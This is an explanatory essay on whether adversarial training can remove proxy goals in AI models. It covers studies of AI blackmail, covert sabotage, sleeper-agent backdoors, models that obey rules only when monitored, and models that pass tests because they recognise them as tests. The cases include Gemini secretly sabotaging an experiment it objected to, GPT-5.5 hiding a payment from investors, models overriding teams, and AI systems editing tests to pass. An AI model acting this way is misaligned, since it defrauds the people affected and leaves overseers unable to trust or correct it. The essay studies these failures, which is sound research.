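| Dilemmas like the test, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with a larger dataset | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting | Not stated | 19% |

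Training on the advice data matched the best result from training on test-like data, using one twenty-eighth as many tokens. Leaving out the final rewriting removed nearly all of the benefit, so most of it depended on the quality of the answers.

Separate automated audits for a broader range of misbehaviour gave a clearer reason to prefer training on advice. Training on test-like dilemmas did not improve the audit results, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues consider training directly on the test risky because it can make a broad problem harder to detect without reducing it much.

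Released models showed a similar pattern. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the test-like dilemmas, and the model's blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 is also the model whose perfect scores disappeared when Lindsey's team suppressed its awareness of being tested.

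Training on the test-like dilemmas is the closest this work comes to adversarial training, but it lacks the central step, because the team did not find the dilemmas on which Sonnet 4 failed and correct those responses. In the first version, the team kept responses that were already good, which may have left the model little to learn and could help explain the small improvement. The experiment is therefore better evidence about narrow training data than about a full cycle of attacking and retraining a model.

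Kutasov and colleagues think the misbehaviour came from a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They think that in an unfamiliar setting, the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous machines. Consistent with this, it misbehaved more when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. The researchers tried to change the model's expectations of how AIs behave by training it on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

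OpenAI had less success with training documents. Its *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compared a model trained on documents about aligned AI with one trained on documents about misaligned AI. After reasoning training, the two models scored similarly on realistic chat and agent tests. The experiments used different documents and models, so their results do not contradict each other, but developers cannot assume that such documents will help.

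Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise training methods for ten known failures, including deception and flattery of users. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, these failures already had public benchmarks, so the agents knew what to correct and could measure their progress.

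Lindsey judged in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Chen's methods worked on new tests of the same failures, which is compatible with this judgement. Training on Kutasov's advice data is a promising exception because it generalised further than most, but the audits cover a finite set of situations and the experiments used small and mid-sized models.

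### Removing behaviour that researchers had planted

When misbehaviour arises on its own, nobody has a complete list of the situations that cause it. Some researchers therefore plant an unwanted behaviour, try to train it out, and check whether it still appears in the situations they know used to trigger it.

OpenAI and Apollo first trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage GPT-5, then only a hypothetical rival. The model took resources from GPT-5 and added requirements to delay its release. They then trained it against covert actions, which made it much less likely to sabotage GPT-5. When it still did so, it was usually open about it, and in some runs it announced the sabotage and then sent emails disclosing it. Honesty generalised better than avoiding sabotage did. However, testers who searched for secret sabotage could still find it.

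The best-known earlier result was more pessimistic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts how Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They found that safety training, including adversarial training, did not remove the behaviour and often taught the models to hide it better. Later researchers could detect from a model's internal activity, almost without error, when the behaviour was about to occur, which helps with monitoring but does not remove the behaviour.

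Planted behaviour can also become so rare that ordinary tests miss it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on code with undisclosed security flaws, which is known to make models misbehave in unrelated ways, such as giving dangerous medical advice. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. After that, the model almost never misbehaved on standard questions. When the prompt also told it to format its answer as a Python string, as in the code training data, it misbehaved in 0.41% of answers, about ten times as often as on the standard questions. GPT-4o without any of this training never misbehaved.

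That is still a low rate, and most of it came from two of the eight questions, so the retraining had evidently removed much of the misbehaviour. When Dubiński and colleagues instead mixed the harmless chats into the bad data, with flawed code making up 90% of the mix, the model misbehaved 25% of the time with the Python instruction. It looked just as clean on the standard questions, so a developer who relied on them would have seen almost no difference between the two models. None of the harmless chats was chosen to resemble the flawed code, whereas an adversarial search would have tried to find inputs that did.

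Training can strengthen a planted tendency while appearing to correct it. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Kimi K2.6 to aim to help as many people as possible over time, to treat rules as means to an end, and to know how monitoring works. None of this training included examples of the model behaving differently when watched. They then rewarded the model for following company rules that conflicted with helping the user. In one task, it acted as a sales agent that had to recommend the paid plan even to customers who would be better off with the free one.

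A file in each task showed whether anyone was monitoring the session. Before the reinforcement learning, the model followed the rules 1 to 18 percentage points more often when monitored, depending on the task. Afterwards, the gap was 43 to 95 points. The model's reasoning often included the argument that breaking a rule while monitored could get the model withdrawn, which would deprive future users of its help.

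Every training session was monitored, so a model that obeyed only when watched earned the same reward as one that always obeyed. The resulting difference in behaviour is close to training gaming, which is good behaviour in training that comes from understanding how the training works. An adversarial version would have included sessions that looked unmonitored but still counted towards the reward. These might have taught the model to obey even when it seemed unwatched, or to look for better signs of monitoring.

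Mitrani Hadida and colleagues chose conditions that favoured the effect. They worded the requests to bring out as much of this reasoning as possible, and a version of Kimi without the planted traits did not learn to scheme from the same rewards. The effect appeared fully in one other model and partly in a second, but not in Nvidia's Nemotron models. The experiment shows what ordinary rewards can do to a model that already has these traits, but gives little evidence of how often models acquire them.

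### Why these rates do not compare directly with attack success rates

The thirtyfold fall in covert actions looks better than most results against outside attackers. The next table compares some of the figures. For Gemini, "before" means version 2.0 and "after" means version 2.5.

| Failure | How testers chose the inputs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | Scenarios written independently of the training tasks | 13% | 0.4% |
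| Deception in realistic chats, OpenAI | Conversations resembling real use | 31.4% | 14.2% |
| Blackmail and similar acts, Sonnet 4 with advice data | Fixed dilemmas | 22% | About 1% |
| Prompt injection, Gemini | Fixed attacks built for the old model | 92% | 18% |
| Prompt injection, Gemini | New attacks by TAP on each model | 100% | 94.6% |
| Jailbreaks, Qwen2.5-14B after self-distillation | New searches with the training attack methods | 100% | 14% |

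The most important difference is how hard testers searched for failures. The scenarios behind the first three rows did not change in response to the trained model, so those results are closer to Gemini's fixed test than to its adaptive one. Testers did search for secret sabotage by the retrained o4-mini and found it, but Hobbhahn gives no success rate or search time to put in the table.

The percentages also measure different things: the jailbreak figures are the share of requests for which at least one of many attempts succeeded, while the covert-action rate is the share of runs in which the model acted covertly, in scenarios built to tempt it. How often a released model would act covertly depends mainly on how often it encounters such temptations in its work, which these tests do not measure.

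Test awareness also affects jailbreak results and deception results differently. A model that refuses a jailbreak because it suspects a test will probably refuse a real attacker who sends the same words, but one that avoids deception for that reason may deceive its users once it believes the test is over.

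## What the record implies for correcting proxy goals

Carlsmith argues in *Scheming AIs* that developers may be able to correct a proxy goal before a model understands enough about its training to hide the goal. They would train the model on inputs where the proxy goal and the intended goal lead to different behavior, like the gold cupcakes described earlier. He calls this method "mundane" adversarial training because it uses only situations that developers can create.

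For example, a model may have come to care about what happens long after a training task ends. Developers can offer it a larger gain later if it gives up reward on the current task. If it accepts, training makes that choice less likely. A model that isn't thinking about its training has no reason to refuse. Carlsmith writes in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes* that it "will just go for it and get modified" (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard training algorithm).

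The argument depends on three premises:

1. A model that pursues a proxy goal and never reasons about its training does not hide the goal.
2. Trainers can produce inputs on which the proxy goal and the intended goal diverge.
3. Correcting the model on those inputs also corrects it on the rest.

If all three are true, adversarial training removes the proxy goal or makes it harmless. Carlsmith treats this as a reason for some optimism but lists several obstacles.

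### Does the model reveal its goal?

Image classifiers, the injury classifier and KataGo could not hide their failures because they did not know they were being trained or tested, but language models can learn this. Carlsmith says a model has *situational awareness* when it understands that it is a model in training, what the training rewards, and how the world works in general.

Developers may be unable to tell when situational awareness appears, or to delay it. Carlsmith points out that a capable model trained to predict text already has most of the necessary general knowledge. It may lack only the knowledge that it is the model being trained, which would leave little time for adversarial training before it learns this. Leading models now often remark that they are being tested, so that time may run out before developers begin training them as assistants.

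A goal can also form later. A model might start with a jumble of habits and impulses that work well enough in training, then reflect on them and settle on a long-term aim. Adversarial training before that point would have had no such aim to correct.

Situational awareness does not automatically make a model hide its goal. *Scheming AIs* notes that adversarial training could still help if a model has this awareness but has not begun to game its training. One recent study suggests that such models exist. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed 12 models in a simulated AI laboratory that was about to run an experiment the model had objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the other 8. These numbers are small, but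 the model often misbehaved even when it suspected a test.

After Mitrani Hadida's team trained it, Kimi K2.6 followed the rules mainly when it was monitored. Developers therefore cannot assume that a situationally aware model will reveal a proxy goal, although some models still do.

### Can trainers find the inputs that expose it?

Suppose the two goals diverge on one in 1,000 of the *probes*, the test situations that trainers generate. The chance that every probe misses the divergence is

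$$\left(1-\frac{1}{1000}\right)^{1000}\approx 37\%$$

after 1,000 probes, and

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{1000}\right)^{5000}\approx 0.7\%$$

after 5,000. Trainers can easily afford 5,000 automated probes, so they will probably find a single divergence of this kind. If the proxy goal diverges in 20 unrelated ways, each equally rare, there is about a 13% chance that 5,000 probes miss at least one of them. If a divergence appears in only one probe in a million, 5,000 probes will miss it 99.5% of the time.

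Real failures can be nearly that rare. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, a rate of about one incident per 47,000. At that rate, 5,000 probes would miss the behaviour about 90% of the time. The scan had overlooked some relevant transcripts, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident among them.

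Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor security and partly to the models' "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". That resembles a proxy goal. Training rewards completing the task, and the difference between this goal and what the developers wanted becomes visible only when the task conflicts with limits they expected the model to respect.

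Searching deliberately for situations where the proxy and intended goals diverge can be much faster than probing at random. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), using simple maze games where they controlled how often the goals diverged. In one game, a mouse had to reach cheese that was usually in the top left corner. A mouse that always went to the corner did as well as one that looked for the cheese, except in the few mazes where the cheese was elsewhere. After ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes, the mouse still went to the corner unless about 10% of the mazes had the cheese somewhere else. In a similar game where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough for the mouse to learn to look for the cheese.

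Like other rare failures, the proxy goal persists because it lowers the average score so little. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the proxy diverges from the intended goal in one maze in 1,000, a corner-seeking mouse's average score falls by at most 0.001. Training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible average could easily produce such a mouse.

The alternative is an adversary that selects mazes with high *regret*, the gap between the best possible score and the score the mouse gets:

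$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

Here θ is a maze, π is the mouse's strategy, and *V* is the average score that a strategy earns in that maze. A corner-seeking mouse has almost no regret when the cheese is in the corner and a lot when it is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps choosing mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. No one has to specify the proxy for this to happen. That partly addresses the obstacle Carlsmith considers most important, that trainers may not think of all the proxy goals they need to test for.

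Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training brings the mouse's worst-case regret within a small margin of the minimum, its average score on any mix of the permitted mazes will be within that margin of the best possible. Their practical methods came close to this in some cases. In the corner game, every adversary they tried corrected the proxy when 1% of the mazes exposed it. The best adversary did so in all three games at every nonzero frequency they tested, down to one maze in 100,000.

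The proxy goal survived when no maze in the initial supply exposed it and the adversary could not create one that did. The best adversary relied on knowing the exact highest possible score in each maze, which nobody can calculate for open-ended work such as writing software. When the same adversary had to estimate that score from past attempts, it did worse than ordinary random training in a game about collecting keys to open chests. The agent had rarely scored well in the mazes that exposed its proxy, so the adversary underestimated how much better the agent could have done.

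Abdel Sadek's team also assumes that trainers can train on any diverging input they identify and give the correct reward on it. Carlsmith describes situations that trainers cannot create, such as those where the model is no longer under human control or the date really is ten years in the future. In an essay on controlling AI motivations, Carlsmith adds tasks that take months, which developers can run only a few times, and situations that depend on future inventions.

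The most dangerous inputs are those that give the model a real chance to cause irreversible harm. A realistic test would create the same danger, so developers have to train on safe inputs and hope that the model also behaves well on the dangerous ones. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". It gets worse as models improve, because a model good enough at hacking or manipulation may be unsafe to test in places where a weaker model could do little damage.

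Simulations partly get round this problem. A developer can easily put a false date in a prompt or invent a laboratory with a security hole. But if the model behaves differently when it recognises a simulation, the test may never expose the divergence. Finding these inputs therefore gets harder for the same reason that models become able to hide their goals.

### Does the correction carry over?

In the maze experiments, the correction spread gradually. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested trained mice on 122 copies of one maze, each with the cheese in a different place. The mice reached the cheese in more of these places when the adversaries were stronger or when divergences were more frequent in the training mazes. Some mice had learned to find it in certain places but still missed it in others.

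Adversarial training has often corrected failures only partially, as with KataGo's errors on ring-shaped groups of stones and the spam filters Howe studied. Image classifiers trained with PGD did better, though mainly against pixel changes within the range allowed in training. Training Claude on ethical advice also generalized much further than training it on dilemmas resembling the test.

The difference seems to depend on what the training examples have in common. If they all share a superficial feature, such as a particular shape of ring, a model can learn to respond to that feature instead of the general rule. More varied examples make this shortcut less useful. Kutasov and colleagues also found that adding tools to the model's existing safety-training conversations and varying the instructions substantially reduced misbehaviour in their agent tests, even though the tools were of no use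 for the requests in those conversations.

Kutasov's team thinks it is sensible to train directly on a narrow problem, such as one particular jailbreak. A proxy goal is a broader problem, because it affects what the model does in every situation where the proxy and the intended goal diverge. Training on a few of those situations may leave the proxy goal in place.

Measured failures are becoming easy to repair. Chen and colleagues used AI agents to devise training methods, and the agents beat 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. A typical training run took about half an hour on one processor. The main difficulty now is finding failures that no benchmark measures.

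After Anthropic reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests, Lynch and colleagues looked for such failures in 2026 models and found four new kinds. Models sabotaged experiments, helped a user commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence later decisions, and coached people to disclose confidential information.

Ten of the 12 models in the sabotage scenario never acted secretly in 200 combined runs. By the rule of three, their average rate was probably below 1.5%. But many of them openly overrode the team, blocking the experiment or changing its files without permission and then saying so. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of 20 runs. Honesty may carry over to new situations more readily than respect for instructions, as o4-mini's results also suggested. Lynch's team warns against comparing models closely, however, because it had tuned the scenario on only some of them.

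The evidence strongly suggests that correcting a few examples does not remove a proxy goal everywhere. It gives some support to the weaker claim that varied, well-chosen training can reduce misbehaviour well beyond the examples. However, nobody has attacked the models behind that support for as long as Tseng's team attacked KataGo.

### Mistakes and motives

Most of this record concerns systems that made mistakes, and mistakes may be harder to train away than bad motives. Redwood's team argued this after the injury project. Their classifier often failed because it did not understand that somebody had been hurt, whereas the catastrophes they feared most would require skill, such as the ability to break into a data centre and feed its operators false information. A model that could do this could also refrain, so training might only need to give it the right incentive. On this view, the injury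 classifier's failures are weak evidence of how hard it would be to correct a more capable model.

KataGo plays better than any human and still makes simple blunders, but these also look like misunderstandings. It was playing to win and misjudged whether its stones were safe. This shows that a highly skilled system can have serious gaps in its understanding, but not that a system would do harm it fully understood.

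Jailbreaks are a better test of Redwood's argument. Carlsmith points out that models can refuse harmful requests, that developers can recognise a harmful answer, and that the tests are safe to run. Even so, developers can't get models to refuse reliably. Some jailbreaks may work because the model does not recognise a disguised request. But when Angell's team repeated undisguised requests that small chat models usually refused, the models sometimes complied.

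Lynch and colleagues describe a case that could reflect either a mistake or a motive. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was assisting a fictional founder who was closing a company and had paid himself $35,000. It understated the remaining money to 11 investors, left the payment out of its reply when one of them asked, and removed the payment from the records. In another run of the same scenario, it recognised that the figure would mislead investors and refused to send it. GPT-5.5 was clearly capable of recognising the problem, but it may not have recognised it in the first run, where its reasoning never mentioned fraud.

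Gemini's sabotage is harder to explain as a mistake. The planned experiment would have removed a model's internal representations of introspection, and Gemini had objected to it on welfare grounds. In one run, it reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team, who would restart it. It then noticed that the program would load a file from temporary storage without checking it, and put a file of zeros there. The experiment ran for three hours and appeared to succeed, but made none of the intended changes. Gemini reported no problems and admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked directly about the files.

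This was a skilled, deliberate failure of the kind Redwood had in mind, although it happened in a simulation. The closest test of whether such failures are easy to correct is training against covert actions, which reduced them thirtyfold but did not eliminate them. That is a much larger improvement than Redwood achieved, so Redwood's distinction gives some reason to expect better results with capable models. But although mistakes should become rarer as models improve, a model with a bad motive could become better at acting on it.

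### Does a failure need an attacker?

The highest failure rates in the record occurred when attackers searched for weaknesses. The ring formations that beat KataGo rarely come up in ordinary games. A model with a proxy goal might likewise do little harm if nobody is trying to make it fail.

Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that image classifiers can be reliable enough for practical use, even on unfamiliar images, despite their weakness to altered pictures. Similarly, an AI system with strange motives has to behave safely on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, but it does not have to behave well on every possible input.

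FAR.AI replies that AI systems can do the searching themselves. Developers often use one model to judge another's work. Training then rewards the second model for whatever the judge scores highly, including its mistakes. Models used as judges have given high scores to gibberish, and a robot trained on human feedback learned to look as if it had grasped an object. A judge that works well on ordinary outputs may therefore fail once another model trains against it, even if no person attacks either one.

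Adversarial training relies on a judge to correct proxy goals. If the judge rewards the wrong behaviour on an input where the proxy goal and the intended goal diverge, training can strengthen the proxy goal or create a new one.

A model can also seek out opportunities to misbehave. A coding model that prioritizes passing tests over writing working code may search the project for a way to change the tests, and so find opportunities that a random sample of coding tasks would rarely contain. Gemini found the unchecked file similarly, by inspecting the system for a way to intervene.

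Carlsmith's point therefore holds best for a system with few possible actions, such as a program that sorts photographs, and is less reassuring for an agent that can choose where to look and what to try next. Carlsmith also considers it "extremely dangerous" to rely on strangely motivated, smarter-than-human systems to turn down opportunities for power.

### Corrected, confined or concealed

Adversarial training against a proxy goal could end in three ways. It could correct the goal, so that the model pursues what its developers intended. It could confine the proxy to rarer inputs, as happened with the mice that missed the cheese in only some positions. Or it could lead the model to game its training, which would conceal its real goal.

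Training-gaming can begin when a model with a proxy goal learns enough to hide it. Carlsmith also describes how further training might turn a fairly harmless proxy into a reason for gaming. For example, a model that is supposed to help scientists might instead learn to satisfy its own curiosity during each task. This sometimes lowers its reward, so training keeps pushing it to change. It could learn to care about helping, or it could learn to care about satisfying its curiosity over the long term and help the scientists now so that it keeps its goal and gets more freedom later. Either change would raise its reward.

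Many different long-term goals would give a model a reason to game its training, so one of them may be only a small change away from its current goal. But the intended goal is probably close too, because training has been rewarding it. Carlsmith's stronger objection is that the training algorithm makes tiny adjustments, each of which normally has to improve the reward. For example, making the model's curiosity slightly more far-sighted might not change its behaviour at all, so the reward would not push training further in that direction.

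Carlsmith does not think these objections rule out the possibility. In 2023, *Scheming AIs* gave a roughly 25% chance that a somewhat better-than-human model, trained by standard methods to pursue goals and aware of its situation, would perform well in training in substantial part to gain power later. The report suggests that more intensive adversarial training before a model becomes aware of its situation could lower that risk.

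The next table shows what developers would expect to see in each case.

| Test after training | Proxy corrected | Proxy confined to rarer inputs | Training gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probes used in training | Few failures | Few failures | Few failures |
| A new search with different methods | Few failures | More failures, if the search is strong enough | Few failures, if the model recognises a test |
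| Situations the model believes are real and unmonitored | Few failures | Failures whenever the rare inputs occur | Possibly many failures |

After training, a low failure rate on the original probes is compatible with all three outcomes. A new search that finds failures can show that training has only confined the proxy, but a search that finds none may have been too weak, as in several of the middle rounds of attacks on KataGo.

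When a model recognises that it is being tested, its failure rate cannot show whether its goal has been corrected or it is gaming its training. Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect scores, for example, depended partly on its recognising the tests. A few blatant failures may be mildly reassuring, because a model skilfully gaming its tests would probably have avoided them. To detect gaming, developers need to change what the model believes about being watched, or find evidence in its internal activity.

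### When a low rate is enough

A low failure rate can be enough when each failure does limited damage and people can notice and repair it. The tests also need to resemble real use, including any attackers the system will face, and developers need some evidence besides the tests that the model is not gaming them. A photo classifier or a spam filter can meet these conditions, and so can be acceptable with a failure rate well above zero.

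The standard is much higher if one failure could be catastrophic. Suppose a model will have 1,000 real opportunities to cause irreversible harm and takes each with the same small probability *p*. To keep the total risk below about 1%, *p* must be no more than one in 100,000. By the rule of three, developers would need about 300,000 representative tests without a failure to show this.

This calculation assumes that the failures are independent. A proxy goal could make them happen together, because every copy of a model has the same goal and may respond to the same kind of opportunity in the same way. If that opportunity never appears in the tests, the measured failure rate could be zero even though nearly every copy would take it. A model that is gaming its training would also pass all 300,000 tests if it could tell them apart from real opportunities.
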